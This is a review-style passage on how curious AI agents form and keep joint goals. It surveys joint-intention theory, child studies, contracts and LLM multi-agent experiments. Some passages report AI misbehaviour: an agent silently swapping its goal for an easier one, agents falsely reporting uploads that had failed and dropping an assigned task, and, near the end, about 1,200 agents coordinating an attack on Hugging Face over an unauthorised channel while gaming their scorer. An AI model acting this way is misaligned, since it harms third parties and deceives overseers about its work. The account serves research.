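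For a *joint intention*, the robots must also mutually believe throughout that they are carrying the table together. This explains why people say "ready" before lifting and "uh-huh" while carrying. It also means that blue cares about pink's part, so if pink's end slips, blue will want to lift again rather than regard its own share as done.

Boredom doesn't fit the first two conditions, because a robot that has lost interest knows that the table hasn't arrived and still could. Boredom can end the commitment only by making q false. If the robots agreed to carry the table for as long as both were learning from it, blue's loss of interest does make q false. But under the definition blue remains bound until *both* robots believe that q is false, so it has to tell pink that it has lost interest. As in bargaining, pink can't easily verify such a claim, so a condition that both can check would work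 better. Levesque and colleagues mention in a footnote that q could be an expiry date, and two curious agents could use a fixed number of attempts.

Two of the theory's simplifying assumptions suit learning agents badly. The first is that partners can always reach mutual belief eventually, which unreliable communication may prevent. The second is that an agent never changes its mind after judging a goal impossible, but a learner often finds that it can now achieve a goal it had ruled out. There is also no joint commitment if either partner doubts the other. The theory specifies exactly what the partners would have to believe, but it gives an agent that maximises its own reward no reason to honour the commitment and no way to tell whether its partner will.

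### Shared plans

*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) starts from the plan instead of the goal. In its main example, a couple named Kate and Dan cook dinner. Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes the lasagne, and they make the dessert together. Neither needs to know the details of the other's dish, but they can't both use the same pan at once.

For the two robots, the recipe is that blue clears the corridor, pink opens the doors, and both then carry the table. They must mutually believe in this recipe, although it can still be incomplete. Each has its own plan for its part, and they share a plan for carrying the table. Grosz and Kraus also distinguish intending *to* do something from intending *that* something happen. Blue intends to clear the corridor, and it intends that pink open the doors. The second intention doesn't commit blue to opening any doors,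 but it stops blue from blocking them with furniture from the corridor and gives blue a reason to consider helping if pink gets stuck.

The two theories differ most over what an agent must tell its partner when it stops pursuing the joint goal. Suppose pink can't open a door. In Grosz and Kraus's model, pink still intends that the table arrive, so it will tell blue about the door if it believes this would help. If pink drops that intention too, it has opted out of the plan, and whether it tells blue depends on its other intentions, such as wanting blue's help with something next week. Levesque and colleagues would require pink to tell blue in both cases. Grosz and Kraus consider their version more flexible and point out that some people explain themselves when they drop out and others don't.

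That flexibility suits curious agents in one respect. An interesting new goal first becomes what Grosz and Kraus call a potential intention, an option that the agent weighs against its existing commitments before adopting it. The agent can then decide that the new goal is worth more than the table, which leaves Blue with less protection. Another requirement doesn't suit learners, because an agent may intend to do only what it believes it can do, and an agent practising at the edge of its ability lacks that belief. Grosz and Kraus concede that this requirement is too strong and would prefer to require a minimum probability of success.

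A third group of theories derives the commitment from the agreement itself. Grosz and Hunsberger's *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* contrasts accounts built on intentions with those of Gilbert and Castelfranchi, in which making a joint commitment creates obligations between the partners. On this view, pink owes blue an explanation even if it wants nothing from blue later.

According to Grosz and Kraus, Nicholas Jennings adapted the joint-intention theory for industrial systems with several agents, and his results showed that representing intentions explicitly helps when events are unpredictable. Tambe (1997) used the convoy example in developing a general model of teamwork for complex, changing settings.

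Dignum and Dignum (2025) argue that agents built on language models typically lack any explicit commitment mechanism, so an observer can only infer their intentions from their behaviour. They give the example of an agent that has to make an appointment with someone who turns out to be busy, and books a meeting with somebody else who is free. The agent has replaced its goal with an easier one, which a partner may find harder to notice than if it had openly abandoned the goal. In the older architectures that Dignum and Dignum would like to revive, an intention is a goal that the agent has committed itself to, and the agent can reason about when to abandon it. For example, an agent booking a flight would stop once it had checked every reasonable route. *Agentifying Agentic AI* is a position paper, and its examples don't show how often the problem occurs.

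### What children do once they have their own reward

Tomasello's account of shared intentionality draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea of shared cooperative activity, in which partners respond to each other's intentions and actions and are committed both to the joint activity and to supporting each other in it. Tomasello and Henrike Moll have argued that this kind of cooperation drove the development of uniquely human thinking. If so, commitment to joint goals should appear early in childhood and hold even when a child has nothing more to gain.

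Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello (2012), in *Children's Developing Commitments to Joint Goals*, tested whether children keep working toward a joint goal after getting their own reward. Forty-eight children, aged two and a half or three and a half, worked in pairs on an apparatus that gave one child her reward early. Her partner could get his only if she kept working with him, though she would get nothing more for it. The three-and-a-half-year-olds eagerly helped their partners, but the two-and-a-half-year-olds did not.

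Hamann and colleagues checked two other explanations for the difference between older and younger children. The older children helped less readily in a control condition in which they had not been collaborating with the partner, which suggests that they were not simply more helpful. A second study confirmed that children of the younger age understood how the task worked, so the younger ones probably knew that their partner still needed them.

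Other experiments found a change at about the same age. In *Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments* (2009), an adult broke off a game partway through. Three-year-olds tried to draw her back in, or waited for her, more often if she had first agreed to play together than if she had just joined in unasked. Two-year-olds made no such distinction. In *Three-year-olds' understanding of the consequences of joint commitments* (Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2013), three-year-olds either agreed to assemble a puzzle with a puppet or worked on their own puzzle beside it. Those who had agreed were more likely to wait for the puppet, help it, and take over its role when necessary, but not clearly more likely to tell on it for cheating.

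An agent that maximises its own reward would behave like the younger children in Hamann and colleagues' study, however well it understood the task, because it places no value on its partner's success. A designer could add this value by having blue count a fraction w of pink's reward as its own. Blue would then stay on the plate if w times pink's expected reward exceeded what blue could earn elsewhere in the meantime. But this would make blue equally helpful to agents it had no agreement with, whereas the children distinguished between partners and bystanders. These studies also don't show what a three-year-old does when a more interesting toy appears, which is the more common temptation for a curious agent.

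### Contracts and penalties

Agents that don't care about each other may still keep an agreement if they lose something by breaking it. For example, they can enter a binding contract that requires an agent to transfer some of its reward to the other if it acts in a specified way. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), by Christoffersen and colleagues, applies this idea to reinforcement learners in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all of them lose if everyone does.

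The size of the transfer determines when an agent will leave. In the earlier example, blue stood to gain 0.41 by leaving and 0.37 by staying, so any penalty above 0.04 would keep it with pink. A large enough penalty would keep blue there even if it found a far more valuable goal. If the penalty instead equals pink's loss, which is 0.37 if pink has nothing else to do, blue will leave only for a goal worth more than 0.74, and its departure will leave blue better off and pink no worse off.

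Contracts need an enforcer and terms that someone can check. Levesque and colleagues observe that contracts between people normally specify concrete deliverables, and that one obliging somebody merely to think about something would be strange. A workable term would therefore be "the table is in the meeting room" rather than "blue did its best". Contracts are harder still for autotelic agents, because each computes its own reward and blue can't give pink any of its learning progress. The training program could adjust both rewards, but then the agents would no longer be acting purely on intrinsic motivation. Blue could also promise to help with a goal of pink's choosing in a later episode, but that promise would need enforcing too.

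When no one enforces an agreement, an agent can punish a partner who breaks it by refusing to cooperate for a while. In 2022, Kramár and colleagues studied punishment for broken agreements among artificial players of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate joint plans that the rules don't require them to carry out. Suppose there are two agents, and one of them, blue, earns 1 from a joint episode and 0.5 from a solitary one, so each refusal lowers its reward by 0.5. Suppose also that rewards lose a tenth of their value with each episode of delay. If blue can gain 0.6 by breaking the agreement once, the threat of a single refusal won't deter it, because that would reduce its rewards by only 0.45. Two refusals would reduce them by 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81) ≈ 0.86, which is enough to deter it.

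Diplomacy players want to win until the game ends, so losing an ally continues to hurt them, whereas curious agents lose interest in a joint goal as they practise it. If the extra value of the joint goal to blue halves each time the two practise it, the episodes that pink refuses would have been worth an extra 0.25, then 0.125, and so on. Even if pink refused for ever, blue would lose only 0.41 in total and would still gain by breaking the agreement. To deter blue, pink would also have to withhold help with other joint goals, including ones they hadn't discovered yet. That would deprive pink too, and pink might be punishing a partner that had failed at the goal rather than broken the agreement.

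### Working out whether the partner has left

An agent can watch for signs that its partner has departed from the joint goal if it can't rely on the partner to say so. *Strategic Task Decomposition in Joint Action* (Gordon, Knoblich and Pezzulo, 2023) describes a model of this type, Bayesian Delegation, which Wu and colleagues published in 2021 and applied to a joint cooking task. An agent using the model infers which subtask each collaborator is working on, then decides whether to help or do something else.

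The inference uses Bayes' rule, which weighs each possible goal by how well it explains what the partner just did. In an invented case, blue starts out 80% confident that pink is still working on the table. It then sees pink turn away. Pink would do this 20% of the time if it were still on the task, perhaps to get round a chair, and 90% of the time if it had left. Blue's confidence becomes

0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.47

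and falls to 16% if pink does the same again, provided that the two movements are independent given pink's goal.

If a joint success is worth twice as much as acting alone, blue does better to leave as soon as its confidence drops below one half. Its confidence drops that far after a single glance, even though pink may only have been avoiding a chair. When pink comes back and finds blue gone, it leaves too. As in the failed convoy, each partner reacts sensibly to what it sees, and the joint goal collapses. Levesque and colleagues' rule prevents this by forbidding blue to act on suspicion, but it leaves blue waiting forever if pink has left without telling it. A workable compromise might be for blue to ask pink when its confidence drops, and to leave only if it gets no answer.

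Inferring goals is also difficult when several goals lead to the same behaviour. In the goal-coordination game, the risky follower, judging only by movements, could easily have mistaken a leader with an individual goal for a committed partner until the leader had what it wanted.

### How long to stay

An agent that never abandons a goal stops exploring, so more commitment isn't always better. The strictest reading of joint-intention theory would keep two learners at an impossible task indefinitely, because no number of failures proves that a goal is unreachable. With a limit on the number of attempts, the agents have to trade one kind of mistake for another. Suppose a pair that is capable of learning a goal has a 2% chance of a first success on each attempt:

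| Attempts before the pair may leave | Chance of giving up on a learnable goal | Attempts wasted on an impossible goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 10 |
| 50 | 36% | 50 |
| 100 | 13% | 100 |
| 150 | 5% | 150 |

The best limit depends on how many of the goals the agents try are impossible and how valuable the learnable ones are, and the agents know neither at the start. The limit should probably be longer for joint goals than for individual ones, because an agent that gives up on a joint goal has to find a partner and agree on the goal again before returning to it, while it can return to an individual goal at any time.

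Commitment to a way of working can also outlast its original purpose. Gordon and colleagues had 24 pairs of strangers move around an online map to collect an exact number of red and blue gems in 30 seconds. The players could see each other but not talk. In half of the 80 trials, a coloured counter showed how many gems of each colour they had. In the other half, a grey counter showed only the total, and players in those trials could succeed much more easily if one took the red gems and the other the blue.

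Gordon and colleagues measured this division with an index that runs from 0.5, when both players take equal shares of each colour, to 1, when each player takes only one colour. Pairs that began with the coloured counter scored about 0.77. Pairs that began with the grey counter scored 0.88, and they still scored about 0.85 after changing to the coloured one, although they no longer needed a strict division. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the division had become a convention, and that the pairs didn't think it worthwhile to switch to another arrangement.

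The arrangement may simply have worked well. These pairs succeeded in 89% of trials with the coloured counter, compared with 78% for pairs that began with it, although these pairs had had 40 more trials of practice by then. Its clearer drawback was unfairness. In some trials three quarters of the gems had to be red, so a strict division gave one player three times as much work as the other. With the grey counter, players in these trials split the work roughly 70 to 30.

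### From repeated patterns to institutions

*Individual and Collective Autonomous Development* (Lippi, Mariani and colleagues, 2021) proposes that artificial agents could turn such habits into institutions. In this scheme, an agent first learns what its own actions do, then how to pursue goals, and then that other agents share its environment. Together, agents learn to communicate and coordinate, and successful patterns of coordination eventually become norms. Formally, an institution is a set of constraints on what agents may do or say in given conditions, along with the commitments and expectations that each message creates.

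In preliminary work on smart homes, Lippi and colleagues let devices in two adjoining rooms learn the effects of their actions. To keep one room light and the other dark, the devices had to agree to leave the curtain between the rooms closed. Lippi and colleagues propose that if the devices kept doing this, each could come to expect it of the other and stop checking, but their experiment did not show this. They cite early studies in which agents learned to follow norms through repeated coordination, but they think general methods are missing, and most systems still rely on norms that a designer wrote.

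Curious agents change goals too often for a norm about any one goal to be of much use. A norm about how to leave a joint goal could last longer. For example, an agent might be expected to finish the current attempt and then tell its partner before choosing another goal. This norm would apply to every joint goal, including ones neither agent has discovered yet, and would delay a bored agent by at most one attempt.

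Lippi and colleagues name two problems that any such norm would face. Agents may learn that free-riding is more rewarding than complying, and they may interpret the same norm differently. Here, an agent might free-ride by leaving only when its partner's favourite goal came up next, even if it always finished the attempt and announced its departure. Two agents that had learned the norm separately might disagree about whether an attempt ends when the first one gets its reward or when both do.

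## Language-model agents that set goals in groups

Two language models can propose a joint goal to each other in plain words. Unlike the agents in the goal-coordination game, they don't have to learn what their messages mean, and they aren't limited to a fixed set of messages. They can also make a counter-offer, ask whether the other is still working on the goal, or say that they have lost interest.

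Agents that share a language still have to come up with goals and choose partners, and they may still have different preferences. Groups of language models can settle on a shared name, and pairs of them reach deals easily, though not very good ones. But in those experiments people wrote the list of names and chose the goods to divide, whereas agents that set their own goals have to think of the options first.

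### What one agent does without a task

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let a small language model, Qwen3-4B, propose its own tasks. At the start of each run, the agent writes down a task, taking into account its long-term memory, a text file. It then plans, writes and runs code, and looks at the result, repeating these steps until it has finished. Finally, it saves a summary. Its instructions are to be curious and to explore the files on its computer.

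The agent solved its own tasks very well but chose them poorly. Over several runs without a user, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for perfect and square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in training data. The agent also repeated tasks when it didn't record doing them, or when it saved the result without the task. It looked through its files only if the prompt encouraged this, and then often reread the same ones. When a user asked for more novelty, the next task was better, but the agent didn't save the advice and soon lost it.

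An agent that chose goals by learning progress would stop writing number checkers once it wrote them reliably. This agent doesn't measure its learning progress, and its network doesn't change with practice, so it can find out what it has already done only by reading its notes.

Two agents might be more likely to choose the same task if their choices are predictable. Suppose a model proposes a calculator 30% of the time, a password generator 20% of the time, and each of ten other programs 5% of the time. Two copies of the model that choose separately will pick the same task with probability 0.3² + 0.2² + 10 × 0.05² = 0.155, compared with 0.083 if all twelve tasks were equally likely. But the agent could do every task on its list alone, so two agents that chose the same task would only produce two versions of the same program.

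These observations are qualitative and come from one small model. Other models also seem to have favourite activities. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), agents without a task either built projects systematically, investigated themselves, or philosophised. These patterns were consistent across models and runs, and the paper attributes them to training data and model design rather than self-awareness. People may not share these habits, according to *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026).

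### Thirteen agents, each alone on an island

A larger model with more time produced a much wider range of goals. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 on thirteen identical simulated islands. Each island had platforms of different heights, two high points called the Peak and the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received text descriptions of its surroundings and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things.

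Each agent ran for 30 hours. A program started it with the word "Begin" and prompted it to continue whenever it stopped, but never gave it a task. Every hour, the program cleared the conversation and reset the island, but kept the agent's own notes and programs. One file described the agent as curious, easily bored and interested in learning, so the prompt encouraged exploration without naming any activity. The experimenters also ran agents built on other models, and five Opus agents with a shorter system prompt and without this file.

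The thirteen agents built towers, climbed, drew figures with blocks, invented sports and tested the physics of the island. They often made things harder for themselves. One agent surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way around it without touching the ground. Another claimed a record of 50 juggling cycles, realised that the catches had been too quick to be real, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Cloos and colleagues regard self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe and lightly held goals as signs of play. When a language model rated the first ten hours of each run on these signs, the Opus agents scored about five times as high as agents built on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

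The experimenters then gave these agents, and thirteen newcomers with empty notes, an hour for each of four tasks:

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
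| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

The experienced agents did better because of their notes, since both groups used the same unchanged model. Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers, but a hard throw of the rock creates more cubes. When the experimenters deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two. Notes could also do harm. One agent had wrongly noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers after the experimenters deleted the claim.

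Each agent was alone on its island, so the experiment could not produce a joint goal. But it suggests how partners might come to differ, because the thirteen agents started out identical and ended up with different interests, skills and beliefs. One of them drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, never recorded how to jump onto a platform, and never stood on one. If a partner proposed building something on the Spire, this agent would have no evidence that it could get there. Grosz and Kraus require agents to intend only what they believe they can do, so it would have to refuse, although it could learn the jump from its partner's notes. Cloos and colleagues suggest that agents share discoveries to correct such gaps and errors.

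### Finding out which partner is any good

An agent that needs help has to choose whom to ask. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice by having an agent pass each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two peers. Peer A answered correctly with probability 0.6 and peer B with probability 0.5, but the agent didn't know this. Before each choice, it saw how often it had asked each peer and how often the peer had been right. The prompt also reminded it that a peer with few attempts might deserve another try.

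The experimenters ran the test 30 times with each of three models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPT-4 and GPT-5. In most runs, the agent settled on one peer within the first few rounds, sometimes the worse one, and asked almost nobody else.

The gap between success rates of 60% and 50% is hard to detect in 50 rounds, so some of these mistakes were unavoidable. Even if an agent asked each peer 25 times, the worse peer would have more correct answers about one time in five. Choosing the worse peer throughout would lead to only five fewer correct answers on average. The results with other success rates are stronger evidence of poor exploration. When peer A was right only 10% of the time and peer B 50%, Qwen still often sent nearly every question to A.

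All three models are old. GPT-4 came out in 2023, the small model Qwen2.5-7B in 2024, and GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two, so newer models may do better. Choi and colleagues, however, consider the problem a fundamental limitation of current agents.

A standard remedy is to give a bonus to peers that the agent has rarely tried. The rule known as UCB, for upper confidence bound, picks the peer with the highest value of

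(success rate so far) + √(log t / n)

where t is the number of the current round and n is how often the agent has asked that peer. Suppose that by round 10 an agent has asked A eight times and got five correct answers, and has asked B twice and got one. A scores 0.63 + 0.54 = 1.17 and B scores 0.50 + 1.07 = 1.57, so the agent asks B next. As B's count grows, its bonus shrinks and its actual record matters more.

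Choi and colleagues checked whether Qwen could apply this rule, with peers that were right 60% and 40% of the time. They counted a run as locked in to the worse peer if the agent chose that peer in most of the last ten rounds:

| How the agent chose | Runs locked in to the worse peer | Expected correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| From the record alone | 50.0% | 20.0 |
| With the UCB formula in the prompt | 23.3% | 13.5 |
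| With UCB scores from a calculator | 0% | 9.9 |
| UCB program alone | 0% | 9.8 |

Each wrong choice reduces the number of correct answers by 0.2, so a loss of 20 means 100 wrong choices, and these runs must have been longer than 50 rounds. The model followed the scores well when a calculator provided them, but often failed to calculate or use them when it had only the formula.

In MACE, the method Choi and colleagues propose, a small program chooses which partner an agent asks, instead of the language model. The program predicts how useful asking each possible partner would be. It bases this prediction on how much the partner's answer differs from the agent's own, how unusual that answer is in the group, how well the partner has done before, and how many rounds of discussion have passed. It adds a bonus for uncertainty, as UCB does, and picks the partner with the highest total. For questions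 with one right answer, the program receives a reward of 1 if the discussion turned a wrong answer into a right one, 0.5 if a right answer stayed right, 0 if a wrong answer stayed wrong, and −0.5 if a right answer became wrong.

In one test, each of ten Qwen agents held a different passage, and only two of the passages were needed to answer the question. Agents that chose partners themselves did worse than agents that chose at random, because they kept asking the same partner while the useful passages moved among the agents. MACE did better than both. It kept its advantage when the experimenters stopped it from learning further, and also on new questions. In another test with four different models, GPT-5 chose Qwen in 294 of 297 exchanges when it decided for itself.

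MACE could not be applied directly to agents that set their own goals, because it needs an answer key to calculate its reward. Such an agent could use its learning progress with each partner instead, but partners would then be harder to compare. Partners improve by practising together, so a pair that succeeds half the time today might succeed nine times out of ten after a month. An agent that gives every new partner two attempts sees only what unpractised pairs can do. Settling on one partner early therefore gives the pair more practice, a benefit that doesn't exist in the arithmetic test, though the agent still has to find out whether the partner was worth choosing.

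### Sharing knowledge while pursuing separate goals

Agents can learn from each other without becoming partners. In *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), groups of three language-model agents played the survival and building game Minecraft for 30 game days. Each agent had its own copy of the same world and its own personality. Every morning, it set itself a goal, listed the steps, and wrote short programs to carry them out.

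At the end of each day, the agent sorted what it had learned. It kept private anything that applied only to its own world, such as where it had left a chest, and shared general lessons and reusable programs with the group. Everyone could use the programs immediately. Every two days, a language model combined the written lessons, merging duplicates and trying to resolve contradictions.

The experimenters compared this with agents that had no lasting memory and with their own versions of two earlier systems, Voyager and Echo. They used two late stages of the game as milestones: obtaining obsidian, which requires diamond tools and work near lava, and using it to build a portal to a dangerous region called the Nether. Each method had ten groups of three agents, all running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

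| Method | Deaths per agent | Made diamond tools | Obtained obsidian | Entered the Nether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 228.9 | 1 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Echo | 73.6 | 26 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| No lasting memory | 27.9 | 16 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenKAGE | 16.2 | 24 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

OpenKAGE agents obtained obsidian with all four language models and entered the Nether with three. None of the 120 agents without lasting memory did either of these things. Much of the drop in deaths with DeepSeek came from agents no longer dying repeatedly from the same cause in the same place.

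The agents showed little preference for their own programs. By day 30, each agent could use about 132 programs, of which it had written about 44. Between 62% and 65% of the programs it ran came from other agents, compared with the 67% expected if it had picked programs at random.

It is less clear how much sharing contributed to the milestones. With sharing switched off, two agents still obtained obsidian and one entered the Nether. If sharing made no difference, a gap as large as six to two would still arise about a quarter of the time, even if all the agents were independent, and agents in the same group are not. Deaths were nearly the same without sharing, at 17.4 per agent. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that ten groups per condition are too few to show which component matters.

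Agents did worse when they shared their written lessons word for word, without merging them, than when they shared nothing. Only 14 agents made a diamond pickaxe, compared with 21 without sharing, and none obtained obsidian. Yuan and colleagues suggest that agents had to read many similar accounts of past failures and found few usable rules among them. This comparison is also uncertain because the numbers are small.

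The experiment also weakly suggests that shared knowledge affects which goals agents choose. Among agents with diamond pickaxes, 18 of 24 in the full system set a goal of obtaining obsidian, compared with 8 of 14 when the lessons were not merged. Agents that read the same advice might choose the same goals without discussing them. But language models already contain a good deal of information about Minecraft, where obsidian is an obvious next step after diamond tools, so agents could also choose this goal independently.

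OpenKAGE doesn't test joint goals. The agents live in separate worlds and exchange neither messages nor materials during play, so one agent can't help another lift anything or get in its way. Every goal is individual, and no two goals conflict. *Wu-Wei in the Machine* (2025) proposes a setting closer to the problem of agreeing on joint goals, a society of agents driven by curiosity without outside rewards, but it offers a framework rather than a test.

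### Dividing the work on an assigned goal

When agents share a Minecraft world, the experimenters usually choose the goal. In *SoMi-ToM*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put three agents in one world and told them what to make together, such as two boats or a stone pickaxe. The agents received the recipe but no assigned tasks, so they had to negotiate who would cut wood, who would craft the parts and who would mine stone. They could also hand materials to each other.

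A boat takes five planks, and the crafting table needed to build it takes four. Two boats therefore require 14 planks, or four logs, since each log yields four planks. Working with a partner saves time, but the goal doesn't require a second agent, because one agent could gather the wood and build both boats. An agent that gets no answer to its proposals can therefore carry on alone.

Each agent sees only its own surroundings and the game's responses to its own actions, so Jane can't tell whether Jack has finished the planks unless he tells her or she sees the result. In 15 of the 35 recorded tasks, Jane also had secret instructions to delay the others, for example with irrelevant talk. The experimenters first had all the agents obstruct each other, but those tasks took too long and rarely succeeded.

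Fan and colleagues used the recordings to test how well vision-language models, which process images as well as text, interpret the agents' actions. On questions about what materials an agent held at a given moment, the models scored an average of 40.1 percentage points below people. On questions about the agents' goals and behaviour in a video of the whole task, the gap was 26.4 points. The models often lost track of materials that an agent had used up, and some based their answers on what an agent had first said it would do rather than on what it did. In a joint task, the second mistake would lead an agent to keep relying on a partner that had announced a goal and then dropped it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are probably out of date.

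*LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) gives agents more to decide. Its agents have equal status and different information, and they have to discuss a problem until they agree on a decision. But people still assign the task, and all the agents receive the same reward, so they never have to reconcile different goals.

### Groups that choose the goal itself

There seem to be no controlled experiments in which language-model agents agree on the goal itself. The closest evidence comes from the AI Village, a public project run since April 2025 by AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI systems can do. Models from several companies each have a computer and talk in a group chat. The project began with four agents and has grown to 27, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The organisers usually set a goal for one to three weeks,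 but every few weeks they let the agents choose.

The AI Village has no control groups, its members change, and people sometimes step in. A language model also writes AI Digest's summaries of each period, which carry a warning that they may contain mistakes. These summaries can show that something has happened at least once, but not how often it would happen again or why.

In their first project, the four agents had to choose a charity together and raise money for it. They chose two, Helen Keller International and Malaria Consortium, and raised $1,984 in 38 days. Picking two charities is one way to avoid a disagreement, but the summary doesn't show whether the agents disagreed.

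When the agents could choose freely, most of them worked alone. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) describes a week in October when the organisers allowed solo or common goals but suggested that the agents shouldn't all pick the same one. One agent made generative art, another a program to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day, and a third a news digest. Some agents collaborated on charts of the agents' personality-test results, but they struggled to send each other data in the right format.

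AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) describes how joint projects formed during a free week in February 2026. The agents began with separate projects. One announced a "time capsule" of the village's history as its personal goal, and others started contributing to it. Later in the week, Claude Opus 4.6 began a log of past events, which several agents expanded from 276 entries to 487 in two days. They divided the village's history into periods and announced which entry numbers they were using to avoid using the same ones.

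In these cases, one agent started something, and the others could see it and decide whether to join, so the first agent didn't have to persuade them in advance. This works well for a log, because the first agent's entries are useful even if no others join, but it would not work for a door that takes two agents to open, because the first agent achieves nothing until a partner arrives.

A group that relies on its members' reports has a problem when those reports are wrong. In the same week, several agents announced that they had uploaded work when the upload had failed without warning, and others later found it missing. In Levesque and colleagues' theory, a partner that believes the table has arrived must make this known, and everyone can then stop. If the belief is wrong, the whole team stops too early, even though every member followed the rules.

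AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!* describes the most direct case of a group choosing its goal. In January 2026, the organisers told the agents to elect a leader who would choose the week's goal. Each agent could approve as many candidates as it liked, and three candidates tied with nine approvals each. DeepSeek-V3.2 won the run-off by seven votes to one, with none for the third candidate, and chose to build a text adventure game. The others worked on it for several days, and after the game's release they re-elected DeepSeek by nine votes to none.

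Nine agents voted in that later election. If about as many took part in the first, nearly all of them approved all three candidates, so their votes gave almost no information about whom they preferred. The agents may have had no strong preferences or been reluctant to reject anyone.

An elected leader that chooses the goal resembles the randomly chosen leader in the goal-coordination game. The followers could discuss the goal in words, but nothing in the summary suggests that any of them resisted it or bargained for a different one. The vote therefore shows that agents can settle on a single goal when they are content to follow, but not what they would do if half of them wanted a different goal.

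### Aims that nobody assigned

Groups in the AI Village have also drifted towards the same aim without choosing it. During a free week in August 2025, the agents spent most of their time documenting faults in their computers that were probably their own mistakes. The following week, they abandoned an assigned debating tournament to do the same, and found that they couldn't reproduce 48% of the faults they had reported. In October, the organisers asked them to stop. According to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), they went back to it when given a free choice in December, until an organiser intervened.

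Every agent has trouble with its computer, and when one agent reports a problem in the group chat, the others have a reason to report their own. That could be enough to produce a shared goal that no agent proposed. The agents' goals matched in this case, but this did the group little good, because matching goals helps only when the goal itself is useful.

A much larger group converged on a harmful aim in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. According to Greenblatt (2026),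 in a summary with the same title, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, used the board between 7 and 13 July. The agents spent part of their effort tricking the program that scored their work.

Large groups of language-model agents can therefore find each other, share what they learn and work towards a common aim for days without being told to. They used a channel that they were not supposed to have, whereas in the landmark room the experimenters had to build the channel through which two agents matched their goals.

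The incident is less informative about how agents with different wishes come to agree. The agents were working under a scoring system, not choosing goals out of curiosity, and any agent that wanted a high score could use a way to fool the scorer. Their goals were probably compatible from the start, and they lost little by helping others. If the scorer had rewarded only the best agent, each would have had a reason to keep its discoveries to itself.

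A joint goal is hard to tell apart from identical individual goals because both can produce the same behaviour. Changing the incentives would show the difference. Agents that each cared only about their own score would stop helping once helping no longer raised it, whereas agents committed to a joint goal would carry on or at least tell the others that they were leaving. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) offers a framework for asking when a group of language-model agents acts like a single agent, and what objective that agent appears to pursue.
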